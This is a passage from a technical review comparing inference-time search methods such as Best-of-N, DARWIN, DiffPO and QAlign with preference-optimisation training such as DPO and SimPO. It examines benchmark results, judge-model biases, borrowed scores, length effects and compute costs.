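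The bias was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. It was 8.9% with a different judge from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and 2.8% with a judge from an older series. Rewriting the students' answers to remove their distinctive style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0% and 9.8%. Telling the judge about the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples reduced a related measure of error from 17.8 to 7.3.

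### Using another judge or human raters

Researchers can test for shared preferences by giving the same answers to a judge from another developer, ideally one that wasn't used to produce the reward model or the preference labels. If the gap between search and training shrinks or reverses, the original judge's preferences probably caused some of it.

Adding a second judge may not reveal a bias that most judges share. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was about zero with Mistral as the student, which could mean that neither favoured its own student or that both liked the same features. Four of Soumik's five judges favoured Markdown, although three different companies made them. Only human raters can expose such a bias, and they have biases too. Dubois and colleagues found that crowdworkers also preferred longer answers. Best-of-16 doubled the average answer length of their SFT model,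 from 278 characters to 570, and reinforcement learning raised it to 637, so raters who like length would favour both methods.

Dubois and colleagues came closest to a direct test in 2023, when they compared Best-of-N with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts, Best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. When people supplied both, PPO won 55.1% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Best-of-1,024 won 50.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

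The experiment changed the labels and the judge together, so shared taste may not be the whole explanation. Dubois and colleagues attribute the different results to consistency. GPT-4's labels varied much less than people's, which makes it easier to train a good reward model and so harder to over-optimise it. Whatever the cause, a comparison that used GPT-4 throughout gave the opposite result to one that used people throughout. A cleaner test would keep the trained models and the search fixed and change only the judge.

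Human evaluation need not be expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on all 805 prompts, compared with about $10 for their simulated judges.

### Why scores from different judge versions cannot be mixed

Two papers may both report an "AlpacaEval 2" score but use different judge models, or different versions of one model. For example, an older judge might score method A at 40% and method B at 35%, while a newer judge that gives higher scores puts them at 50% and 45%. Under either judge, A is ahead by five points. But a reader who compares A's score from a paper using the older judge with B's from a paper using the newer one would conclude that B is ahead by five.

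Length control does not solve this problem, because it estimates each prompt's difficulty from the official judge's verdicts on the leaderboard models, and another judge's verdicts might give different estimates. MT-Bench scores are also hard to compare. The null model's 9.55 came from GPT-4 Turbo grading only first turns, so it is not comparable to scores that GPT-4 gave to both turns.

Judge models can change even when researchers want to keep them fixed. Li and colleagues had to replace Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 partway through their study because Google had withdrawn the older model. Norman and colleagues warn that companies update hosted models unannounced. Their own results come from five weeks in March and April 2026, and models with the same names may behave differently now.

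A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even with the same version and the most predictable settings. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on the same answers. One changed its verdict at least once on about 21% of the items and the other on about 7.5%. The same model won overall in all ten runs, so this variation mostly averages out. But changing the judge can shift every verdict in the same direction, and the only reliable remedy is to rerun the same judge on both methods' answers.

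## Search against DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench

The DARWIN experiment compares search with six preference-optimisation methods on both benchmarks. *Reward Steering with Evolutionary Heuristics for Decoding-time Alignment* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, claimed that DARWIN outperformed many preference-optimisation methods. *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the language-processing conference NAACL, claimed only that DARWIN performed comparably to preference-tuned models. Even this weaker claim fits one of the paper's two models much better than the other.

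### The experiment

Hung and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and lacked the compute for larger models. They chose FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM as their reward model for its ranking on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, and did not tune these settings.

The sample budget is the number of drafts, so three cycles of DARWIN count as 15. A larger version writes two drafts for each rewritten instruction, for a total of 30. The tables also include DARWIN's replacement step without rewritten instructions, and ARGS, which adds a reward to every token. Among the tuned models, R-DPO is DPO with an extra term that discourages long answers, and ORPO, like SimPO, uses no reference model.

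| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC | WR | Length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, one answer | 26.0 | 25.3 | 1,899 | 8.1 |
| ARGS | 22.5 | 20.4 | 1,789 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-15 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 2,023 | 8.7 |
| Replacement only, 15 drafts | 32.6 | 27.2 | 1,715 | 8.3 |
| DARWIN, 15 drafts | 30.5 | 33.9 | 2,211 | 8.4 |
| DARWIN, 30 drafts | 33.1 | 35.6 | 2,171 | 8.3 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 27.4 | – | 8.0 |
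| KTO | 33.1 | 31.8 | – | 8.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 35.6 | – | 8.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 1,837 | 8.0 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 37.8 | – | 8.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 1,825 | 8.0 |

| Mistral-7B-Instruct | LC | WR | Length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, one answer | 17.1 | 14.7 | – | 7.5 |
| ARGS | 18.2 | 15.1 | 1,623 | 7.3 |
| Best-of-15 | 25.4 | 22.9 | 1,793 | 7.9 |
| Replacement only, 15 drafts | 28.6 | 20.5 | 1,375 | 7.7 |
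| DARWIN, 15 drafts | 26.1 | 25.4 | 1,926 | 8.2 |
| DARWIN, 30 drafts | 26.8 | 24.8 | – | 8.0 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 24.9 | – | 7.7 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 23.6 | – | 7.7 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 20.3 | – | 7.8 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | – | 7.6 |
| R-DPO | 27.3 | 24.5 | – | 7.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | – | 7.6 |

### Behind on Llama, level with DPO on Mistral

On Llama, the best LC score from search is 33.1, which DARWIN reached with 30 drafts per prompt. That beats ORPO and ties KTO, but it is 7.2 points behind DPO and 11.6 behind SimPO. Sampling error would not easily explain gaps that large. Search raised the untuned model's LC score by 7.1 points, about half of DPO's 14.3-point gain.

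The raw win rates are closer. DARWIN with 30 drafts is only 2.3 points behind DPO, a gap that could be due to chance. But its answers were 18% longer than DPO's, which may have raised its raw win rate.

On Mistral, replacement without rewritten instructions has the best LC score of any search method, 28.6, and only SimPO scores higher. Its lead over DPO depends on the length correction, because its answers averaged 1,375 characters, about a third shorter than those of the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Its raw win rate (WR), 20.5%, is below that of every tuned model except IPO. DARWIN with 15 drafts roughly ties with DPO on both measures, scoring 26.1 on LC and 25.4 on WR against DPO's 26.8 and 24.9.

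Hung and colleagues go further and write that on Mistral, DARWIN beats every tuned model except SimPO. On WR this is true by half a point. On LC, the only DARWIN setting that beats R-DPO uses two cycles and 20 drafts. It scores 27.5, but its WR of 24.3% is below those of DPO, R-DPO and ORPO. No single setting beats all five on both measures. SimPO leads the best search result by 3.5 points on LC and 9.4 on WR.

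The best search score is also the highest from 15 settings, excluding ARGS. If all 15 were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.4 points, the highest would overstate their quality by about 2.4 points. The real settings differ in quality and share the same prompts, so the overstatement is probably smaller, but the 1.8-point LC lead over DPO on Mistral is small enough for the overstatement to matter. The tuned models benefited from similar selection, because Meng and colleagues tuned each method's settings and reported the best result.

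### Copied scores in the same table

Hung and colleagues ran only the search methods themselves. They took the scores of the untuned models and all six tuned models from the SimPO paper. The table therefore combines two experiments, and even the gain from search over the untuned model could partly reflect a difference in set-up.

A second experiment gives some idea of how large that difference is. To test search on top of tuning, Hung and colleagues generated new answers with the DPO and SimPO versions of Llama and measured their raw win rates again:

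| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WR in the SimPO paper | WR when Hung and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.9 | 36.4 |
| SimPO | 40.5 | 36.9 |

SimPO lost 3.6 points, more than its original lead over DPO. On the new figures, DARWIN's 35.6% with 30 drafts is only 0.9 points behind DPO and 1.4 behind SimPO. Search may therefore have come close to matching both on raw win rate on Llama. Hung and colleagues did not give new LC scores, so it is unclear whether the much larger gap on LC would also shrink. They also did not retest the untuned model. If its score would have dropped too, search improved it by more than the table shows.

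### Different reward models

Search also used a different reward model from training. It used FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, while the tuned Llama and Mistral models were trained on PairRM's preference labels for their own answers. With ArmoRM's labels, Llama scored 48.2 after DPO and 53.7 after SimPO. These scores are probably the better comparison because ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters, like the reward model that guided DARWIN. The best search result is 15 points below the DPO score and 21 below the SimPO score.

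That comparison is imperfect too, because ArmoRM may be a better reward model than FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. If so, some of the extra gap comes from the reward model rather than the choice between training and search. Running DARWIN with ArmoRM, or training DPO on preference pairs labelled by FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, would separate the two effects.

### No Best-of-N result at 30 drafts

Hung and colleagues treat Best-of-N as the main competing search method and write that DARWIN with 30 drafts has a budget comparable to Best-of-32. But they report Best-of-N only for 5, 10 and 15 drafts, so there is no Best-of-N score at the same budget to compare with their best DARWIN score.

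On Llama, Best-of-5, Best-of-10 and Best-of-15 have LC scores of 26.6, 28.5 and 29.9, which rise almost linearly with the logarithm of N. Extending this trend gives a rough estimate of 32 for Best-of-30, compared with DARWIN's 33.1. DARWIN's lead on LC would therefore shrink from 3.2 points over Best-of-15 to about one point over Best-of-30. The same calculation for WR gives about 33%, compared with DARWIN's 35.6%. These estimates rely on only three values of N, and the real curve might flatten earlier. It already seems to on Mistral, where Best-of-15 scored a point lower than Best-of-10 on both measures.

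At 15 drafts, where both methods have results, DARWIN beats Best-of-N on LC by 0.6 points on Llama and 0.7 on Mistral. Its WR lead is 3.2 and 2.6 points, but it takes more than four times as long to run. Doubling DARWIN's drafts to 30 raised both scores on Llama. On Mistral it raised LC by 0.7 points and lowered WR by 0.6, so the extra drafts gave almost no overall gain.

### MT-Bench and its judge

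Search looks best against preference tuning on MT-Bench. On Llama, Best-of-15 scored 8.67, above the untuned model and every tuned one. On Mistral, DARWIN scored 8.24, compared with 7.8 for IPO, the best tuned model. Hung and colleagues suggest that tuning does not prepare a model for MT-Bench's follow-up questions because preference data consists of single questions and answers, whereas search adapts to the conversation it is given.

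The DARWIN paper also reports a 1.4-point lead over IPO on Mistral, but its table shows a lead of 0.44, which is small for MT-Bench's 80 questions. Best-of-N on Llama scored 8.49 with five candidates, 8.34 with ten and 8.67 with fifteen. More candidates should raise the score if they have any effect, so the drop at ten shows how noisy the benchmark is.

It is also unclear which model judged the answers. Hung and colleagues name GPT-4 Turbo, but the scores they copied from Meng and colleagues, who used both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as judges, are the ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave much lower scores. It gave the untuned Llama model 6.9, compared with 8.1 from GPT-4, and it gave SimPO 7.0.

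If GPT-4 Turbo did judge the search results, search leads tuning by far more than the table shows. Best-of-5 would have gained 1.6 points over the untuned model by choosing among five answers, while no tuned Llama model gained more than 0.1 under the same judge. That is hard to believe, so GPT-4 probably judged everything and the text is wrong about the judge. Either way, a lead of a few tenths between two separate experiments is weak evidence that search does better than training.

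ARGS's score of 3.2 for Llama on MT-Bench is another reason to be cautious about the set-up. With the same model, ARGS won 20% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, about five percentage points less than the untuned model. A system that did so badly on 80 ordinary questions would be unlikely to do that well on 805 others, so something specific to MT-Bench, such as the handling of the second turn, may have gone wrong.

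### Search on top of a tuned model

An operator can also run search on a model already trained with preference optimisation. Hung and colleagues did this with the DPO and SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives raw win rates.

| Method | DPO model | SimPO model |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| Best-of-15 | 42.0 | 47.9 |
| DARWIN, 5 drafts, replacement every 40 tokens | 47.1 | 46.2 |
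| DARWIN, 15 drafts, replacement every 40 tokens | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| DARWIN, 15 drafts, replacement every 80 tokens | 50.6 | 50.6 |

DARWIN added about 14 points to each tuned model, compared with 8.6 points to the untuned model with the same number of drafts. The combined methods reached 50.6%, about level with the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. The best search on the untuned model reached 35.6%.

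The baking-soda example shows why the gains can add up. Tuning at β = 1 and Best-of-4 each raise the probability of the best answer, C, from 0.10 to 0.34. Best-of-4 on the tuned model raises it to 1 − 0.66⁴ = 0.81. Tuning makes good answers more common, so a small sample is more likely to include one for search to pick.

The two steps here also used different reward models. If r₁ is the reward behind the tuning and r₂ the reward that guides the search, tuning followed by search aims, roughly, for

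p_SFT(y|x) · exp( r₁(x,y)/β₁ + r₂(x,y)/β₂ ) / Z(x).

This is the shared target with a weighted sum of two rewards. An error that both reward models make, such as overrating long answers, has more influence on the sum than an error that only one makes.

The main reason for caution is response length, since Hung and colleagues reported only raw win rates for these combinations. On the untuned model, DARWIN with 15 drafts raised WR by 8.6 points but LC by only 4.5. If the same proportion held here, about half of the 14-point gain would remain under length control, which would still be a useful improvement over DPO alone.

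The results with DPO and SimPO show that search and preference optimisation can be combined. They also weaken the comparison in the main table, because the "untuned" chat models may already have had some preference optimisation. The results labelled as search alone could therefore come from search on a lightly tuned model, and the gap between them and DPO could reflect a difference in the amount of tuning.

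### DiffPO, a model that rewrites the answer

*DIFFPO* (Chen, Chai et al., 2025) compares DPO, SimPO, Best-of-N, ARGS and its own method in the same set-up, so its table does not depend on scores from other papers. Soujanya Poria, one of DARWIN's developers, is a co-author.

Their method leaves the language model's weights alone, as search does, but it does not choose among candidates. A second model, which they train once, rewrites the finished answer. To make the training data, they collected answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from several models and had ArmoRM score them. The highest-scoring answer became the target and the others became the drafts to improve. Training used two losses:

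- An imitation loss teaches the rewriting model to write the best answer one token at a time, as in supervised fine-tuning.
- A consistency loss gives the model the opening tokens of a worse answer and penalises it when its prediction for the next token differs from the one it makes after the same number of tokens of the best answer.

At inference, the original model first writes an ordinary answer. The rewriting model reads the whole answer at once and predicts the next token at every position. These predictions form a new draft, which the model rewrites in the same way. Chen and colleagues compare this with image generators that turn noise into a picture over several steps. Because the model updates up to 256 tokens in parallel, it needs fewer passes than it would to write the answer from the beginning.

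The rewriting models come in three sizes. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions were trained from Google's Gemma 2 chat models, and the 8-billion version from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives LC scores on AlpacaEval 2. Best-of-4 used ArmoRM to select answers.

| Method | Llama-3-8B SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 22.1 | 36.8 | 20.2 | 32.8 |
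| ARGS | 9.1 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 26.6 |
| Best-of-4 | 35.1 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 47.2 | 31.3 | 35.6 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPO, 8 billion parameters | 36.2 | 36.4 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| DiffPO, 9 billion parameters | 49.7 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 56.2 |

Search did much better here than in the DARWIN experiment. With only four candidates, it beat DPO and SimPO on length-controlled (LC) win rate for both SFT models and came within about two points of DPO on both Instruct models. It trailed SimPO by 7.5 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where SimPO also led in the DARWIN experiment. But on the SFT models, search had lower raw win rates than the tuned models. On the Llama SFT model, it won 32.3% of comparisons, compared with 36.8% for DPO and 41.0% for SimPO.

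Best-of-4 raised the LC score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 8.3 points. In the DARWIN table, Best-of-5 raised it by 0.6, although that figure compares a new score with a copied one. ArmoRM may explain some of the difference, which would mean that the reward model matters more to search than a few extra candidates. The two papers agree better on ARGS, which lowered the model's LC score by 3.5 and 5.0 points. On MT-Bench, Chen and colleagues measured 6.8 for both ARGS and the model's ordinary answers, so the score of 3.2 for ARGS in the DARWIN table probably came from a fault in that experiment.

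### What the length cap changed

The scores in Chen and colleagues' table are not comparable with those in other papers. They limited answers to 256 tokens, but the tuned Llama models usually write about 1,800 characters, so the limit would cut off many of their answers. Yet they measured a raw win rate of 42.1% for the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with the 25.3% that Meng and colleagues measured. Truncation should not raise the win rate against the same baseline, so the baseline or the judge was probably different too.

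The cap on answer length affects MT-Bench scores more than any method does. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ordinary answers scored 6.78 with a limit of 256 tokens, 7.87 with 512 and 8.00 with 2,048. The 8-billion-parameter rewriting model raised the score by 0.24 under the shortest limit. Under the longer limits, it changed the score by −0.12, +0.01 and +0.02, so it helped this model only when the cap had cut answers short. The 9-billion-parameter model raised the score by 0.3 to 0.7 at every limit.

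The cap may have lowered the scores of DPO and SimPO in the same way, since an answer that would run to 400 tokens loses its ending. Best-of-N is partly protected because the reward model can give a higher score to a candidate that finishes within the limit. The near-tie between Best-of-4 and DPO on the Instruct models might therefore disappear without the cap.

### A rewriting model or a better model

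The 9-billion-parameter DiffPO model beat every tuned model, but this is weak evidence about search because it started from Gemma-2-9B-it, which Meng and colleagues scored at 51.1 on LC, far above the 26.0 they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When it rewrites a weaker model's draft, the user may simply be getting Gemma's answer. The 8-billion-parameter version, built on the same Llama model whose answers it rewrote, gained nothing on AlpacaEval 2, with 36.4 against 36.8.

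The scores on other models point the same way. The table shows LC before and after the 9-billion-parameter model rewrote the answers.

| Model that writes the draft | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO | 47.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO | 52.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 46.1 | 58.2 |
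| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 58.9 |

The drafts' scores differ by 39 points and the rewritten answers' scores by 9, so the final score depends mostly on the rewriting model. The draft still matters, since the 1-billion-parameter model's draft led to the worst result. Chen and colleagues did not report how well the trained 9-billion-parameter model does when it answers the prompts directly, which would show how much the rewriting adds.

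The second step improved the DPO and SimPO models even after preference optimisation, as DARWIN did with tuned models. Tuning first added 10.4 points with DPO and 15.7 with SimPO without the rewriting model, but only 2.7 and 3.8 points with it.

These results extend DiffPO to larger models, up to Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, but Chen and colleagues did not run Best-of-N or preference optimisation on those larger models. Their comparison of search with DPO and SimPO, like that of Hung and colleagues, covers only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which date from 2023 and 2024.

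## Comparisons at equal compute and with rule-checked instructions

The comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench rely on a judge model, and in the DARWIN experiment, search and training also used different reward models. Faria and Smith ran a more even test with Tülu 3, whose developers released an SFT model, a DPO model trained from it on preference pairs, and a reward model trained on the same pairs, each with 8 billion parameters. Faria and Smith ran search on the SFT model with that reward model and gave the DPO model a similar inference budget. They scored the outputs with answer keys and programs.

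### How QAlign revises an answer

Their search method, QAlign, keeps one current answer and revises it repeatedly:

1. Sample an answer from the SFT model and score it with the reward model.
2. Pick a random position in the current answer, with every token equally likely.
3. Keep the text before that position and let the SFT model write a new ending.
4. Score the new answer and switch to it with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new), where r is the score and L the length in tokens. Otherwise keep the old answer.
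5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps and record the current answer after each one.
6. Return the recorded answer that is most like the others.

Suppose the current answer has 40 tokens and a score of 1.2, and QAlign randomly picks token 13 as the place to start rewriting. It keeps the first 12 tokens, and the SFT model writes 38 new ones, for a 50-token answer that scores 1.0. Faria and Smith used β = 0.5 in this test, so the reward term is exp(−0.2/0.5) = 0.67. Multiplying by 40/50 gives 0.54, so QAlign switches to the new answer 54% of the time even though its score is lower. If the new answer had scored 1.4, the product would have been 1.19 and QAlign would always have switched.

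The length ratio corrects for the random choice of where to cut. Any given position is chosen with probability 1/40 in the old answer and 1/50 in the new one, so without the ratio it would be easier to move to a longer answer than to move back, and answers would tend to get longer. The rule leaves out the SFT model's own probabilities because that model writes the new endings, so likely endings already come up more often.

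With these acceptance probabilities, the chain of answers settles into the shared target distribution. The baking-soda example shows why, assuming all three answers have the same length and every cut falls at the first token. At β = 1, the target gives answer B a probability of 0.378 and answer C 0.343. When the chain follows this distribution, it moves from B to C in 0.378 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.038 of its steps, and from C to B in 0.343 × 0.30 × exp(−1) = 0.038. Moves between every other pair also balance, so the proportions do not change.

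After a million steps, QAlign would still give the rambling answer A 28% of the time, while Best-of-N with a million candidates would always return C. As with Soft Best-of-N, a larger budget only brings QAlign closer to a fixed target. Soft Best-of-N draws every candidate from scratch, whereas QAlign can keep an opening that has led to good answers and try other endings. However, neighbouring answers in the chain share much of their text, so 1,024 steps are equivalent to fewer than 1,024 independent draws from the target.

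### Choosing by word overlap

For maths and multiple-choice questions, step 6 is a majority vote on the final answer. Open-ended answers almost never repeat word for word, so on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, Faria and Smith instead used ROUGE-1, which counts the words two texts share in any order. QAlign returns the answer with the highest average overlap with the others.

Take a prompt that asks for a use of baking soda without the word "well", and these three sampled answers:

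- "It cleans ovens and sinks"
- "It cleans ovens well"
- "Use it as a mild antacid"

The two answers about ovens share three words, which gives an overlap of 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67. The three answers' average overlaps with the other two are 0.42, 0.43 and 0.19. The vote picks the answer with the highest average, "It cleans ovens well", which breaks the rule.

Choosing the sample that overlaps most with the others selects a typical answer. This helps when most samples follow the instruction and failures are unusual, but the choice does not depend on the instruction. Common implementations of ROUGE also ignore capitalisation and punctuation, so whether a sample follows an instruction to use only lowercase or no commas may not affect the choice.

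### QAlign against DPO

Every method in the table used 1,024 samples per question. The weighted vote takes ordinary samples from the SFT model and weights each in proportion to exp(r/β), so that it has the same target distribution as QAlign. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test.

| Model and method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
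| SFT, Best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| SFT, plain vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| SFT, weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| SFT, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO, plain vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Faria and Smith write that QAlign outperforms DPO on a range of datasets that includes IFEval. QAlign's average across the five tests is 1.5 points higher, but DPO leads on three of them, including IFEval. QAlign's average lead comes mostly from TruthfulQA, and without that test the averages are 70.9 for QAlign and 70.7 for DPO. QAlign seems to have matched DPO on maths and knowledge questions and done better on questions about common misconceptions.

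IFEval is the only test of instruction following in this comparison. DPO's lead of 0.8 points is about four prompts out of 541, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points if the two scores came from separate samples. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) also suggests that IFEval has little power to distinguish models. It compared models that had undergone DPO on different groups of layers, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero in 27 of 28 comparisons. The result therefore supports a tie between QAlign and DPO when both use word-overlap voting.

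Best-of-N scored 59.3 on IFEval, far below the 72.6 that the SFT model reached by voting without a reward model. The gap is much too large to be due to chance and fits the pattern of over-optimisation, but it is not evidence against Best-of-8 or Best-of-16. Faria and Smith note that Best-of-N improved at first and then declined, and that the decline began at a smaller budget here than with a reward model built specifically for maths.

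Voting contributes more to QAlign's gain than the reward model does. Faria and Smith report that QAlign's average is 57% higher than that of a single answer, so a single answer scores about 43. A plain vote on the SFT model reaches 62.3, so voting accounts for roughly 19 of the 24 points gained and the reward model for the other 5. On GSM-Symbolic, a maths test with altered questions that made the reward model less reliable, QAlign only matched plain voting.

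DPO was also tested with a method its training did not prepare it for, choosing among answers by word overlap. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) point out in *Compute Aligned Training* that ordinary fine-tuning improves single answers, although the operator may later filter or combine many. They derive training losses for the combined result and report much better returns from extra samples than standard training gives. Faria and Smith also did not list a score for one ordinary DPO answer, which is what most operators would serve, so readers cannot tell from the table whether choosing by word overlap helped or hurt the DPO model on IFEval.

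### How much preference optimisation adds on IFEval

A method may need only a small gain on IFEval to match DPO. In the table above, DPO improved the plain vote by 3.6 points. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) ran IFEval with four random seeds and found that an SFT model obeyed every instruction on 52.3% of prompts, compared with 54.9% after DPO and 54.0% after SimPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a loose accuracy of 39.6% before tuning, 40.7% after DPO and 42.8% after SimPO. Scores differ so much between papers that only the gains are worth comparing, and these are between one and four points. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO added 14 points to the same Llama model's score.

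Training can improve on DPO for instructions that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model improved on both IFEval and maths when training continued from the best DPO models, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers a program accepted. Search could use the same programs to pick among candidates, but the operator would first have to recognise each constraint in the user's request.

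A general reward model is a poor substitute for a program that checks whether an answer follows the instruction. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 160 prompts with a checkable constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence. One of the four answers to each prompt obeyed the constraint, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A reward model trained on Tülu 3's preference pairs, starting from Tülu 3's SFT model, was right 35.6% of the time. QAlign used the same recipe. The best model tested, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, was right 66.3% of the time. Best-of-N might do much better on IFEval with the Skywork model, but this needs testing.

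### The same reward models for search and for training

Malik and colleagues also used the same reward models for Best-of-16 and for reinforcement learning with PPO, both starting from Tülu 3's SFT model. They averaged the PPO results over nine tasks and the Best-of-16 results over a different set of seven, so the two columns below can't be compared. On the nine tasks, the SFT model scored 54.1 and the DPO model 60.3.

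| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | After PPO (nine tasks) | Best-of-16 (seven tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3 SFT, good settings | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Built on Tülu 3 SFT, worse settings | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

PPO scored about the same with the better and the worse Tülu-based reward model, but Best-of-16 scored more than five points lower with the worse one. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated with Best-of-16 results at 0.87. Search seems to benefit more steadily from reward model accuracy than PPO does, since PPO levelled off at about DPO's score once the reward model was decent.

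The Llama-based reward model was the most accurate of the three and gave the best search result, but PPO with it barely improved on the SFT model. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a reward model from the same family as the model being trained. Search has a practical advantage here, because an operator can immediately use the strongest reward model available.

### When search has used as much compute as training

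Faria and Smith estimate that Tülu 3's DPO training took 1.75 × 10^19 operations, or 6.5 × 10^13 per preference pair. A rough check supports this. Running a model over a text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass used to adjust the weights takes about four more. DPO also runs the SFT model over each text for comparison, bringing the total to about eight. For 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so the estimate corresponds to one pass over pairs with about 1,000 tokens each, or two 500-token answers.

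With 500-token answers and a reward model of equal size, Best-of-16 adds 2.5 × 10^14 operations per query, about twice the earlier figure for Best-of-8. After about 70,000 queries, Best-of-16 has used as much compute as the DPO training.

QAlign needs less compute per sample because it rewrites only half the answer on average, and both models can reuse their calculations for the unchanged half. With 1,024 steps, it generates about half as many tokens as 1,024 full answers would contain. Scoring brings its total compute back up to roughly what the DPO model uses for its 1,024 votes, so the comparison above was well matched.

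| Method | Extra operations per query | Queries until search equals DPO training | Queries if the operator must also train the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 70,000 | 18,000 |
| QAlign, 1,024 steps | 8.2 × 10^15 | 2,100 | 530 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1,100 | 270 |

The last column assumes that the reward model is trained with one pass over the same pairs. This training doesn't need the comparison with the SFT model, so it takes about three quarters as much compute as DPO, or 1.3 × 10^19 operations. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes produced a better reward model. With two passes, training the reward model would take more compute than DPO, even before search handled its first query.

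However, a reward model can serve several language models, and many good reward models are free to download. In those cases, the third column is the relevant one. Either way, answering a few hundred queries with QAlign uses less compute than a DPO run, and answering a hundred thousand uses many times more.

### Rewriting without a reward model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the same cut-and-rewrite procedure with no reward model. Their target is the language model's own distribution raised to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. For example, one opening might lead to a single answer with a probability of 0.40 and another to two answers with 0.25 each. With squared probabilities, a low temperature favours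 the second opening (0.50² against 0.40²), but the power target favours the first (0.40² against 0.25² + 0.25²), which leads to the most likely answer.

Karan and Du generated each answer in blocks of 192 tokens with ten rewrites per block, which took 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. They compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and estimated that their sampling takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over the same number of problems, if GRPO generates eight answers per problem. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% of the problems with ordinary sampling, 62.8% at a low temperature, 70.6% with the rewriting method and 74.0% after GRPO.

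On AlpacaEval 2, the same model's length-controlled score was 7.1 with ordinary sampling, 8.6 with rewriting and 7.6 after GRPO. This is weak evidence about preference optimisation, because the GRPO model had been trained on maths problems. All three scores are very low. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, low-temperature sampling scored slightly higher than rewriting (18.2 against 17.7).

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later reported less favourable results when it applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a hard school maths competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, rewriting and ordinary sampling both solved 10.0%. On 30 problems from 2025, rewriting solved 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but always taking the most likely token solved 13.3% in a single attempt. Rewriting also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition.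 Repetitive text is highly probable under a language model, so a target built only from the model's probabilities can favour it. QAlign's target also includes a reward, which should offer some protection.

### Waiting time, memory and ways to save both

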